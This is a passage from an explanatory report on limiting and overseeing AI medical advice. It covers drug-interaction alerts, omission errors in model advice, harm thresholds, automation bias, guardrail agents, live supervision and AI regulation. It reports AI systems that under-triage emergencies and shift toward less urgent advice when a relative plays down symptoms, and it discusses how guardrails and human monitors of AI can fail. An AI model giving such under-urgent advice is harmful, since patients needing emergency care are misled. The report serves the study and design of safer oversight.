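The common antibiotic trimethoprim–sulfamethoxazole can strengthen the effect of warfarin, an older anticoagulant, enough to cause serious bleeding. In *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction*, Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) tested a very strict restriction, a block on prescribing the two together, in a randomised trial at two academic medical centres in Philadelphia.

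Researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to either a block on ordering a drug or the hospitals' usual practice. They called the block a "nearly hard stop" because it left a narrow way to get the order through. They counted an alert as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. That happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) with the block and 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the control group.

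The block clearly changed prescribing, but the trial ended early, after about six months, because four patients in the group with the block had their treatment delayed. Two had to wait for the antibiotic and two for warfarin.

If clinicians with the block had behaved like the control group, they would have dropped about 26 of the 194 orders. They dropped 111, so the block prevented about 85 more orders, or about 21 for each known delay. Whether that benefit outweighs the harm depends on what would have happened to those 85 patients. Many would probably have been fine, since doctors can monitor a patient's clotting and adjust the warfarin dose. The trial measured success by orders rather than bleeding, so it cannot settle the question. The ratio is also very uncertain because it is based on only four known delays.

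A doctor can still prescribe without a recommendation, so withheld advice should usually cause shorter delays than the blocked orders in this trial. This is less likely to hold for a junior doctor on a night shift, or for a patient at home with nobody else to ask.

### Harm from what an answer leaves out

Most safety checks look for something wrong in the model's answer. Recent studies suggest that serious errors more often come from something missing.

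*First, Do NOHARM* (2025) tested 31 language models on 100 real cases that primary-care doctors had referred to specialists for advice. Each of 4,249 possible steps in managing these patients received three expert ratings, so the researchers could penalise a model for leaving out a necessary step as well as for recommending a harmful one. The models' advice could have caused severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases, depending on the model. Omissions accounted for 76.6% of the errors.

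The best models scored 9.7 percentage points higher on safety than generalist physicians, so these results do not mean that patients would be better off without AI advice. If a model is safer than the doctor who would otherwise decide alone, withholding its answer can make care worse. Models have improved since the study, so their error rates may now be lower.

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot that answers health questions from the public. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) tested it on 60 cases written by clinicians, covering 21 areas of medicine. They presented each case in 16 versions and collected 960 answers.

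ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of the cases that clinicians considered emergencies. It recognised textbook emergencies such as strokes and severe allergic reactions. But for diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, and for impending respiratory failure, it advised patients to seek an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. In borderline cases, its advice changed much more often if a friend or relative in the case description played down the symptoms (odds ratio 11.7), and most of these changes were towards less urgent care.

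These were written cases, and a real patient might add details or ask again. The results also describe only one product, soon after its launch. Still, a content filter would miss failures like these. "See a doctor in the next day or two" contains no dangerous dose, diagnosis or banned word, and it is good advice for many patients, but it is dangerous for someone who needs an ambulance.

### Why deleting cannot fill a gap

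Some filters can only remove material from an answer. Let R be everything that a safe answer must include, O what the model's answer includes, and F what is left after filtering. Since the filter only removes things, F is a subset of O, and so:

(items in R missing from F) ⊇ (items in R missing from O)

A filter that only removes advice cannot fix omissions, and it may remove something else that the patient needed. If a set of answers contained 1,000 errors in the proportions that NOHARM found, about 766 would be omissions and 234 would be harmful recommendations. A perfect filter would delete the 234 harmful recommendations but leave the 766 omissions. A filter that withheld whole answers would also create new omissions wherever a harmful recommendation appeared alongside a necessary one.

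Fixing an omission requires adding content. Safety filters in control engineering do this by replacing a rejected action with a safe one, but the right replacement is harder to specify for medical advice. The physician's ratings of withheld cases in Wu and colleagues' pilot suggest that a fixed message may be too general to help.

A hospital can also write rules about what an answer must contain. For example, if a patient with diabetes reports vomiting, deep rapid breathing and confusion, the answer must include an instruction to get emergency care. To apply such a rule, the hospital has to check the patient's message as well as the model's answer, because the answer alone does not show what is missing. This makes the rule much harder to apply than a list of banned words. Basu and colleagues' results on real patients' text messages illustrate this difficulty.

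ChatGPT Health already added one kind of content to its responses, a message directing people with suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that the message appeared unpredictably, and more often when users described no specific method of suicide than when they described one. Adding content therefore needs as much testing as removing it.

A second model can sometimes supply what the first one left out. In the NOHARM study, combining different models reduced harm by 8.0 percentage points compared with using a single model. The hospital can also send the case to a person, but this helps only if that person knows which question is unanswered and has time to answer it.

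### Setting the threshold

To decide when to withhold advice, a hospital has to compare the harm from showing a bad recommendation with the harm from making a patient wait. Let p be the probability that a recommendation is wrong, H the average harm if the system shows a wrong one, and D the average harm from withholding one. Withholding is better when:

p × H > D, or equivalently p > D ÷ H

This is Chow's rule, except that D is now the harm patients suffer while they wait for something to replace the advice. D is small if a pharmacist answers within minutes and larger if nobody is available until morning.

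The earlier dosing model was wrong in 5 of 500 high-confidence recommendations, 15 of 300 medium-confidence ones and 40 of 200 low-confidence ones. We assume that each wrong dose that reaches the doctor causes 10 units of harm on average. The table shows the total harm under three policies and three assumptions about the wait.

| Policy | Pharmacist answers in minutes (D = 0.2) | Answer takes a few hours (D = 1) | Nobody until morning (D = 3) |
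|---|---|---|---|
| Show everything | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Withhold low confidence | 240 | 400 | 800 |
| Withhold low and medium confidence | 150 | 550 | 1,550 |

In the middle column, for instance, withholding only the low-confidence group lets through 20 wrong doses, which cause 200 units of harm, and makes 200 patients wait, which causes another 200.

The best policy differs between columns, although the model makes the same mistakes in each. If a pharmacist is on hand, the hospital should withhold both low- and medium-confidence advice. If an answer takes a few hours, the hospital should withhold only the low-confidence advice. If nobody can answer until morning, withholding even the low-confidence advice does more harm than good on these numbers.

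That last result mainly supports putting a pharmacist on call at night. If the system shows every recommendation at night, the total harm is 600 units, compared with 150 if a pharmacist can answer quickly. Night cover would therefore prevent 450 units of harm over the example's 1,000 recommendations, and the hospital can weigh that reduction against the cost of the cover.

Individual patients can differ greatly from the averages. One more night without an anticoagulant usually does less harm than one more night without an antibiotic for a serious infection, so a hospital should set D separately for different kinds of treatment. H also varies with who sees the advice, because an experienced specialist may catch a wrong dose that a patient at home would take. Showing the dose to the specialist therefore carries less expected harm, which justifies a looser threshold.

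Restrictions based on authority, such as those for a suspended licence, do not depend on this calculation. The hospital still needs to know D in these cases, because it must provide the patient with another source of help.

The same comparison shows why limits need review when the technology changes. Suppose that without a height limit, only one in 10,000 low-altitude avoidance commands would concern a real threat, and parked aircraft would cause the rest. Allowing these commands would make sense only if missing a real threat was at least about 10,000 times as bad as an unnecessary manoeuvre. If transponder data then removed 99% of the false alarms, about one command in 100 would be real, and the threshold would fall to about 100 times as bad. The case for suppressing the commands would be much weaker, even though the likelihood and severity of collisions had not changed.

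A hospital can estimate H from wrong doses that reached patients, because these usually result in an incident report. D is harder to measure, because when a patient gets worse while waiting for advice, it may be hard to tell whether the delay was the cause. The hospital could record every recommendation its system withholds, when the doctor got an answer elsewhere, and what happened to the patient in the meantime. Reviewers investigating a bad outcome could then check whether the system had withheld advice, much as the NTSB checked which commands TCAS had suppressed.

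## Is a human reviewer enough?

A human reviewer catches some of an AI system's mistakes, accepts others and sometimes makes good advice worse. How often each happens depends partly on when the reviewer sees the advice and what the reviewer can do about it. For the edoxaban patient, a hospital could choose among three designs:

- With user review, the ward doctor sees "edoxaban 60 mg once daily" and decides alone whether to prescribe it.
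- With prior approval, the recommendation goes to a pharmacist, and the ward doctor sees it only after the pharmacist has approved or corrected it.
- With live supervision, the system talks directly to the doctor or patient while a qualified person watches and can stop the exchange.

### When the user is the only reviewer

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of user review, run in Pakistan in 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate a language model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

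Physicians with the unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with the unaltered advice and 76.1% with the flawed advice. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

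These averages cover all six cases, but only three included wrong advice, so they understate its effect. If the two groups did equally well on the other three cases, the wrong advice lowered the reasoning score by about 28 points in the cases where it appeared.

The trial had no group that worked without AI, so some physicians given flawed advice may have been wrong only because they lacked the help the other group got, not because the advice misled them. Another experiment suggests that wrong advice itself causes errors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations lowered diagnostic accuracy significantly below baseline.

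Experience reduces the effect of wrong AI suggestions on human reviewers but does not eliminate it. *Augmentation or erosion* recounts an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

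In these experiments the researchers chose the errors and made them common. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, instead studied errors that a model made on its own. They built CORA, an assistant that looks up medical literature and cites it in its answers. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 multiple-choice questions on skin disease. After each question, they saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own answer.

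Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. What they did when CORA disagreed with them depended heavily on whether its citations seemed to support its answer:

| Situation | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong at first, CORA right: physician switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
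| Physician right at first, CORA wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

The physicians were good at rejecting wrong answers that lacked support but poor at it when the answers appeared to have support. The numbers in the bottom row are small, and nobody randomly assigned the citations, so the questions with convincing citations may also have been harder. Still, the result is relevant to the edoxaban patient. If a model recommends 60 mg and cites his creatinine of 1.0, that number is in his record, and a busy doctor could easily miss that the test is fourteen months old.

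The counts in the paper also imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. The physicians would therefore have scored about five percentage points higher by always accepting its answer. Doing so would be risky outside the study, because the questions came from public benchmarks that the model may have seen in training. CORA scored 62.2% with a Llama 4 model on open-ended questions from newer case reports, although the two scores are not directly comparable because the question formats differed.

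Other studies have found little harm from automation bias. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists read tissue samples with and without an AI system, which was not a language model. Accuracy fell after AI assistance in 32 observations (0.6%), and only 12 (0.2%) met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI output.

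*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for signs of automation bias in real consultations. If physicians had been copying the chatbot's assessments, their clinical notes should have differed from those of physicians who worked without it. A classifier distinguished the two sets of notes barely better than chance. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but the test would probably miss an occasional wrong suggestion that a physician accepted.

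Much of the disagreement disappears once the results use the same denominator. The rate of harm from misplaced trust is roughly:

share of cases where a physician is misled = share where the AI is wrong and the physician would have been right × share of those in which the physician gives way

In Chanda and colleagues' study, CORA was wrong and the physician initially right in 48 of 736 decisions, or 6.5%. The physician deferred to CORA in 17 of those 48, or 35%. Those 17 are 2.3% of all decisions, which would mean about 230 patients a day in the imagined hospital group with 10,000 recommendations a day. The trial in Pakistan inserted errors into half of the cases, so it measures how vulnerable physicians are to a wrong recommendation, not how often they would encounter one.

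Clinicians deferred more to an AI's suggestion if they saw it before forming their own judgement, according to research described in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. Chanda and colleagues had every physician answer first, so their study may underestimate how readily physicians defer when the advice is already on the screen. A hospital could ask doctors to enter their own dose before the software shows the model's, but this would reduce the time saving that makes decision support attractive.

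### When a physician must approve the plan

Google's g-AMIE is the most thoroughly studied example of prior approval for a conversational medical AI. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which adapts Google's earlier AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) to interview patients without advising them.

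The system has three agents. A dialogue agent asks about symptoms and medical history, forms a list of possible diagnoses, and asks further questions to narrow it. Before each reply reaches the patient, a guardrail agent checks it for individualised medical advice, which the researchers define as a diagnosis or a management recommendation tailored to the patient. If it finds any, it revises the reply, up to three times. After the interview, a third agent writes a clinical note and drafts a message to the patient with a diagnosis and next steps.

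An overseeing physician then reads the note and draft message alongside the full transcript, and can edit any part of the note or message. The physician either authorises the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. This review can happen hours after the interview, so the physician does not have to be available while the patient is typing.

The guardrail agent holds back every individual diagnosis and plan, good or bad, until a physician has seen it. Because the agent does not judge whether a diagnosis is right, its task is much easier than deciding whether 60 mg of edoxaban suits a particular patient, but individualised advice can still be hard to identify. When three medical students labelled 1,309 turns from earlier AMIE conversations, they agreed only 80% of the time on what counted as individualised advice.

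Vedadi and colleagues tested the system with patient actors who played 60 written scenarios. Each actor went through the same scenario once with g-AMIE, once with a primary care physician who had only a few years of independent experience, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The clinicians worked under the same ban on individual advice as g-AMIE and wrote the same kinds of notes. Twenty physicians with more experience then reviewed the notes without knowing who or what had conducted the interview, and other physicians rated the results.

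| Measure | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual medical advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Most likely diagnosis was correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Overseer accepted the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Overseer's edits improved the diagnosis | 6.7% | 16.7% | 20.0% |

g-AMIE followed the restriction about as well as the nurse practitioners and physician assistants did. One evaluator rated each interview. Six g-AMIE interviews had a possible breach, but the evaluator was not certain in any of them that the reply contained medical advice. In one borderline case, g-AMIE suggested that a patient keep a more detailed log of blood pressure readings. The comparison with the early-career physicians is less fair, because physicians learn to link history-taking with diagnosis,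 and these physicians had no training in withholding medical advice.

The review itself contributed much less to quality. The overseers' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in 4 of the 60 scenarios and worsened them in 13 (21.7%). If edits were equally likely to help or harm, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in 20, so it is weak evidence that editing lowers quality. These figures give little reason to think that the overseers improved the diagnoses overall. Evaluators also judged that the overseer had not edited the patient message appropriately in 43.3% of cases.

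Distrust of AI is an unlikely explanation because the overseers were not told which notes came from g-AMIE, though they may have guessed because its notes were long. Vedadi and colleagues suggest several other explanations. g-AMIE's diagnoses were already better, so edits were less likely to improve them and more likely to make them worse. The overseers had no specific training for the task, and they and the evaluators may have imagined different clinical settings. Some edits shortened the note by removing the reasoning behind a diagnosis, which an overseer might consider an improvement but an evaluator might not.

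The overseers did catch some errors. Like the clinicians, g-AMIE sometimes got the patient's statements wrong. In one case it missed pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. Vedadi and colleagues report that overseers consistently corrected such errors, which can be found by comparing the note with the transcript. Their edits also improved the follow-up plans. The review thus seems to have worked best where the overseer had something definite to check against.

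Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 60% as long as a full text consultation had taken a physician in an earlier study. The 40% saving is approximate because it compares two different studies, and it is modest for a design meant to let a few physicians oversee many conversations. Overseers said editing was mentally demanding, and g-AMIE's notes took slightly longer to review than the clinicians' notes.

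The study does not show how many dangerous plans an overseer would stop. Unlike the researchers in Pakistan, Vedadi and colleagues did not plant errors in the notes, so the 93.3% acceptance rate could reflect good drafts, lenient review or both. The overseers also had only two options, and several said afterwards that they wanted to be able to call the patient, order a test or send an ambulance.

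### When a supervisor watches

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tried live supervision with real patients. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults with urgent care appointments at a Boston primary care clinic chatted with AMIE up to five days before their visit. This version could discuss possible diagnoses directly with the patient, as topics to raise with the doctor. A physician watched each chat live over a video call with screen sharing.

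The supervisor had to stop the chat in any of four situations:

- There was an immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or someone else.
- The interaction with the AI was causing the patient significant emotional distress.
- The supervisor saw a potential for clinical harm in the conversation.
- The patient asked to end the session.

The supervisors did not stop any of the 100 chats. In three cases, the supervisor spoke to the patient during or at the end of the chat. One asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, one explained when to seek emergency care, and one corrected AMIE's statement that an operation was still to come when it had already happened. After every chat, the supervisor held a debriefing in which they could correct errors.

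By the rule of three, no stops in 100 chats is consistent with a true stop rate of up to about 3%. The researchers also switched to a smaller, faster model after 50 chats because of delays, so there is even less evidence about each model.

The patients were also at relatively low risk. Clinic staff had already screened out anyone who needed emergency care, and the study excluded pregnant patients and those with mental health complaints. Patients knew that a physician was watching, which probably discouraged some from testing the system's limits. Brodeur and colleagues present the work as a feasibility study, and it shows that a clinic can run such a system under close supervision, but it provides little evidence about rare harms.

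The absence of stops is even weaker evidence of how good the supervisors were. If no chat became dangerous, none of them had to recognise danger and act in time. If one did and the supervisor missed it, there would still have been no stops. The three remarks show that supervisors were paying attention, but also that the criteria left room for judgement, since another physician might have stopped the chat in which the patient's symptoms suggested a possible emergency.

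Live supervision also takes a lot of physicians' time. Every chat occupied one physician from start to finish, in addition to the one who later saw the patient. A health system might accept this during a trial, but it could not supervise every conversation this way and still save staff time. Vedadi and colleagues describe a less time-consuming variant at the telehealth company Alan. Its chatbot, Mo, answers patients, and a general practitioner rates each reply within 15 minutes and can edit it or take over. However, the patient might act on a bad reply before the practitioner reviews it.

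As a further layer of review, the patient's own doctor was supposed to receive the transcript before the appointment. In 16 of the 60 visits for which doctors returned a survey, they had not had a chance to read the transcript or its summary. Staff had to email the transcripts because AMIE was not connected to the clinic's record system. The doctors still examined these patients themselves, so the missed review probably mattered little. It would matter more with a dosing adviser if everyone assumed that someone had already checked the dose.

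### Should automatic checks come first?

One could conclude from this evidence that reviewers cannot cope with the volume of advice, so automatic restrictions should remove bad recommendations before people see them. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* argues that a nominal human in the loop is not enough when clinicians cannot reliably detect errors, lack time to examine outputs or face too many of them.

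The volume is a problem. If a pharmacist needs five minutes to judge a recommendation, the hospital group's 10,000 a day would take about 833 hours, or more than 100 eight-hour shifts. Twenty pharmacists working one shift each would have less than a minute per recommendation. Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a registry entry for the trial in Pakistan, lists fatigue on long shifts among the factors that may lead doctors to accept AI advice uncritically.

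But none of these experiments varied the reviewers' workload, so they do not show how quickly review gets worse as workload rises. The wrong advice lowered the scores of the physicians in Pakistan even though they had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, so review can fail without a heavy workload. Giving reviewers more time may therefore help less than a hospital would hope.

Automatic checks can greatly reduce the number of answers pharmacists have to review. The check that Wu and colleagues put around the large Llama model withheld about 2% of answers. For the hospital group, that would be 200 cases a day, which would take a pharmacist about 17 hours to review. But if pharmacists saw only those cases, nobody would review the other 9,800 before they reached the ward, including any with errors the check cannot detect. The physician in that study rated 5 of 30 delivered answers as potentially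 harmful.

A check is most useful when it catches errors that reviewers would otherwise accept. Suppose 100 wrong recommendations reach doctors who would have been right on their own, in the same proportions as in Chanda and colleagues' study. About 52 lack a convincing citation, and the doctors accept about 4 of them. The other 48 appear to have support, and the doctors accept about 31. A check that removed the entire first group would prevent only about 4 mistakes, while one that removed half of the second group would prevent about 16.

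This favours simple rules about facts that a reader tends to overlook. The twelve-month limit on creatinine results is a good example, because an old result looks like valid support for the dose. A filter that blocks answers with no source would be easier to justify to a hospital's board but might add little to what the pharmacist already does.

A check can also warn the reviewer instead of withholding the advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases using recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's general benchmark accuracy and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and numerical rating that the researchers derived from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher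 (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The benefit could be slight or substantial, or anything in between. Half the recommendations were wrong, so a warning light had many more chances to help than it would on a ward. A green light on a wrong answer could also make physicians less careful, as a convincing citation could. That would be most likely when all the models make the same mistake.

### What restriction leaves for people to do

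There is more direct evidence for the opposite conclusion, that restricting advice without competent reviewers only moves the problem. g-AMIE's guardrail sends every diagnosis and plan to a physician, so the patient's care depends on what that physician does with them. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the weaker models' low violation rates likewise depended on a clinician taking over the cases that the check withheld.

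To be competent, a reviewer needs to be better than the system at the specific task under review. Experience does not guarantee this. The overseers of g-AMIE had a median of 12 years' experience, but their edits did not reliably improve its diagnoses. Medical Economics reports research in which adding a human to check the work significantly lowered performance on tasks where AI alone did better than people. It also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that physicians working with AI did not outperform the AI alone.

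These comparisons concern average performance, and a reviewer might still be worth having if they prevented a few disastrous errors but introduced several minor ones. A hospital could also limit what the reviewer changes. For the edoxaban patient, the pharmacist could confirm the date of the kidney test, ask about recent illness and check whether the patient takes an interacting drug, since the model may lack these facts. If the model has all the facts and has proved more accurate than pharmacists at choosing a dose from them, the hospital has less reason to let a pharmacist replace its dose on a hunch. The pharmacist would instead record the disagreement and call the prescriber.

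It would also help to know which cases most need a human reviewer. Brodeur and colleagues found that AMIE's confidence was not associated with the accuracy of its diagnoses, although it rose as the conversations went on. A clinic that sent physicians only the cases where AMIE was least confident would probably have chosen little better than at random. Sorting cases by possible harm is safer. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* recommends matching the level of review to the clinical risk, so staff might audit administrative tasks afterwards but approve treatment decisions in advance.

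The two conclusions are therefore more compatible than they first appear. Automatic checks should enforce definite rules on every recommendation, including those that a reviewer will see. Reviewers should handle the cases the checks withhold, high-risk advice, and a random sample of the rest, because only a sample of what passed can reveal errors that the checks were not written to find. If the hospital has too few staff for this, a stricter filter will not make up for the shortage, because someone must deal with each additional recommendation it withholds.

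### Whether oversight continues after launch

Researchers usually study reviewers for a few weeks or months, with the reviewers' knowledge. They know much less about whether hospitals keep reviewing once a system is in routine use. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved clinicians during development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight after launch.

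Yesil's conclusion that oversight "vanishes the moment the software goes live" goes further than the finding. A study can leave out a mechanism that exists, particularly if its authors were mainly interested in accuracy, and twelve published studies are a small and probably unrepresentative sample of hospitals. The finding does suggest that researchers have treated continuing oversight as a minor matter, and it leaves other hospitals with few worked examples to copy.

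*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a broader, national sample of US hospitals, in which 58.1% monitored their AI after implementation in 2024. Most of those did not continuously check for drift, a gradual change in a model's inputs or performance. This monitoring is also different from having a clinician review recommendations. A hospital could track its model's accuracy every month without anyone checking individual doses. Even if a pharmacist approved every dose, the hospital might never measure how many errors the pharmacist missed.

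Approval rates alone don't show how well review is working. A pharmacist who approves 98% of doses may be reviewing an excellent model or may have stopped reading closely. To find out which, the hospital could add a few recommendations with known errors to the pharmacist's queue and count how many the pharmacist catches, with a safeguard that keeps the errors from reaching a ward.

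## Who sets the limits, and what does the law require?

No single body knows enough to set every limit on an AI adviser. Current law mostly regulates products and their users, and leaves most limits on individual recommendations to the companies that make the systems and the organisations that use them. Whoever writes a limit also has to keep it up to date, because a check that correctly enforces an outdated rule can still do harm.

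### What each candidate knows and answers for

Even the simple check on edoxaban involves several decisions. The dose for each level of kidney function comes from clinical trials and the drug's label. The twelve-month limit on kidney tests depends on a judgement about how quickly kidneys can fail and how easily a ward can repeat the test. The best fallback depends on who is on duty. People who understand one of these may know little about the others.

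| Who could set the limit | What they know best | What they often cannot see | What they mainly answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model developer** | How it trained the model and where the model tends to fail | The patient, the ward and the local rules | The model's general behaviour |
| **Product maker** | What the product is for and how it did in tests | Tonight's staffing and test delays | Its claims about the product, and defects in it |
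| **Hospital** | Its own patients, laboratory and on-call staff | How the model works, and how it failed at other hospitals | The care its patients receive |
| **Professional body** | The accepted standard of care | The details of each product | Its members' standards and conduct |
| **Legislator** | Which risks the public will accept | Individual cases and recent technical changes | The law itself, to voters |

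The organization accountable for an AI system's use is often not the one that knows the most about the system. The developer sets some limits through training, long before a hospital is involved, but is furthest from the patient who gets a wrong dose. The hospital has to answer for that patient's care but may know little about the model.

A sensible division would assign each limit to the people who understand it and must answer for it. Professional bodies would set doses and minimum testing standards. The product maker would specify which patients and tasks its tests covered, and the hospital would set deadlines and fallbacks. Legislators would determine which decisions a machine may make. A hospital could tighten a limit on its own but would need agreement from whoever set it before loosening it. Tightening would also require evidence, because withholding advice can harm patients.

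### Europe regulates the system and its oversight

The main safety duties in the European Union's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. An AI dosing adviser would probably be one, because the category includes AI in medical devices that need an outside safety assessment.

The European Commission's text of *Article 9* requires risk management throughout a system's life. The provider (the company that puts the system on the market) must first reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible. It must then control the risks it cannot eliminate and give the hospital the information it needs. Before release, it must test the system against metrics and probability thresholds defined in advance. The twelve-month check would fit as a control on a remaining risk, but the article does not specifically require it or say how many wrong doses are acceptable.

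The European Commission's text of *Article 14* of the AI Act requires that people be able to oversee the system during use, disregard or override its output, and bring it to a safe stop. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the hospital to carry out, or do both. It must also enable reviewers to stay aware of automation bias. The trial in Pakistan suggests that awareness is not enough, since flawed advice misled even physicians trained to evaluate AI critically. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that by focusing on providers, the law neglects design and context as causes of the bias.

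The European Commission's text of *Article 15* requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy in its instructions and to make the system as resilient as possible to errors. Backup or fail-safe plans are one way to achieve that resilience. Recital 75 of the Act, which DATUREX reproduces, gives the example of a mechanism that safely interrupts a system operating outside predetermined boundaries. An output restriction could serve that purpose, but recitals explain a law and do not impose duties.

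These articles therefore regulate the product and the reviewer's means of control, but they don't determine whether the system may display a particular recommendation, such as tonight's edoxaban dose. A separate chapter of the Act covers general-purpose models.

The duties in the three articles do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit assessment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. According to National Law Review, medical devices are in the later group.

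The amendment also requires the Commission to specify, by August 2027, where existing product law already gives equal protection. The Commission can limit the duties in Articles 9 to 15 in those cases. The amendment also clarifies a grace period for systems already on the market. If a company lawfully sells its first unit before the deadline, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. The vendor of a dosing adviser might therefore hesitate to rebuild a weak safety check if the work could count as a significant change.

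The maker's description of a product can also affect whether the duties apply. Under the amended definition, a "safety component" is a component that is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. The European Union says in a recital that AI intended solely for "user assistance" does not perform a safety function. The maker of an adviser for chemical plant operators might describe it as user assistance, but would still have to consider whether wrong advice would endanger people or property.

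The same amendment is one of the few legal texts that mention both training and runtime restriction. It bans AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent, and lists possible safeguards, including refusal training, output controls and runtime guardrails. Providers can choose among them as long as the result is adequate, so they need not use both training and runtime restriction.

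### How the FDA treats a single recommendation

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January, explains which decision support falls outside the legal definition of a device. The guidance is not binding, and the FDA still listed it as final in September. To fall outside the definition, software must meet four criteria:

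1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a raw heart trace.
2. It works with medical information, such as laboratory results and clinical guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

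The edoxaban adviser should meet the first two, because a creatinine result in a patient's record counts as medical information. The third is harder to meet, because "Edoxaban 60 mg once daily" is a single specific treatment, which the FDA does not regard as support for the doctor's judgement. One of the FDA's examples of acceptable software gives a doctor a prioritised list of treatments for atrial fibrillation.

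The FDA now makes an exception for software that recommends a single option. The agency does not intend to enforce its device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Its examples include software that suggests one specific antibiotic for a doctor to consider. This removes an incentive to add worse alternatives to a good recommendation just to make a list.

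For the edoxaban patient, the exception seems to depend on the same missing fact as the hospital's check. Only one dose may be appropriate if this morning's creatinine is 1.0, but more than one answer is still possible when the latest result is fourteen months old. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA does not define how developers should decide whether a single recommendation is clinically appropriate. Because the FDA classifies a software function by its intended use, it is also unclear how the agency would treat a function that correctly narrows the choice to a single dose for most patients but narrows it too early for a few.

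To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that software identify the information it needs and show the doctor any missing, corrupted or unexpected values. The adviser would tell the ward doctor that the kidney test is out of date. But the FDA does not tell the maker to withhold the dose, so the doctor still has to notice the warning and act on it.

The agency says that automation bias increases when a decision is urgent, because the user has less time to consider other information, so it excludes urgent decisions from the fourth criterion. Under *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease can qualify for the exception, but a version that predicts an event within the next 24 hours remains a regulated device, as does software that raises an alarm for sepsis. The same edoxaban recommendation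 would also make the software a device if it went to a patient instead of a doctor.

If an AI system is a medical device, its maker may have to meet requirements such as FDA review before sale, but that status does not make the system's recommendations illegal. The FDA regulates the product, although it decides how based on the form, urgency and audience of the recommendations.

### A ban in Illinois and a permit in Utah

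Illinois directly regulates AI recommendations in therapy through its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which took effect in August 2025. The act prohibits licensed therapists from letting AI make independent therapeutic decisions or communicate therapeutically with clients. AI may draft therapeutic recommendations or treatment plans only if the therapist reviews and approves them. Companies may not offer AI therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it, and fines can reach $10,000 per violation.

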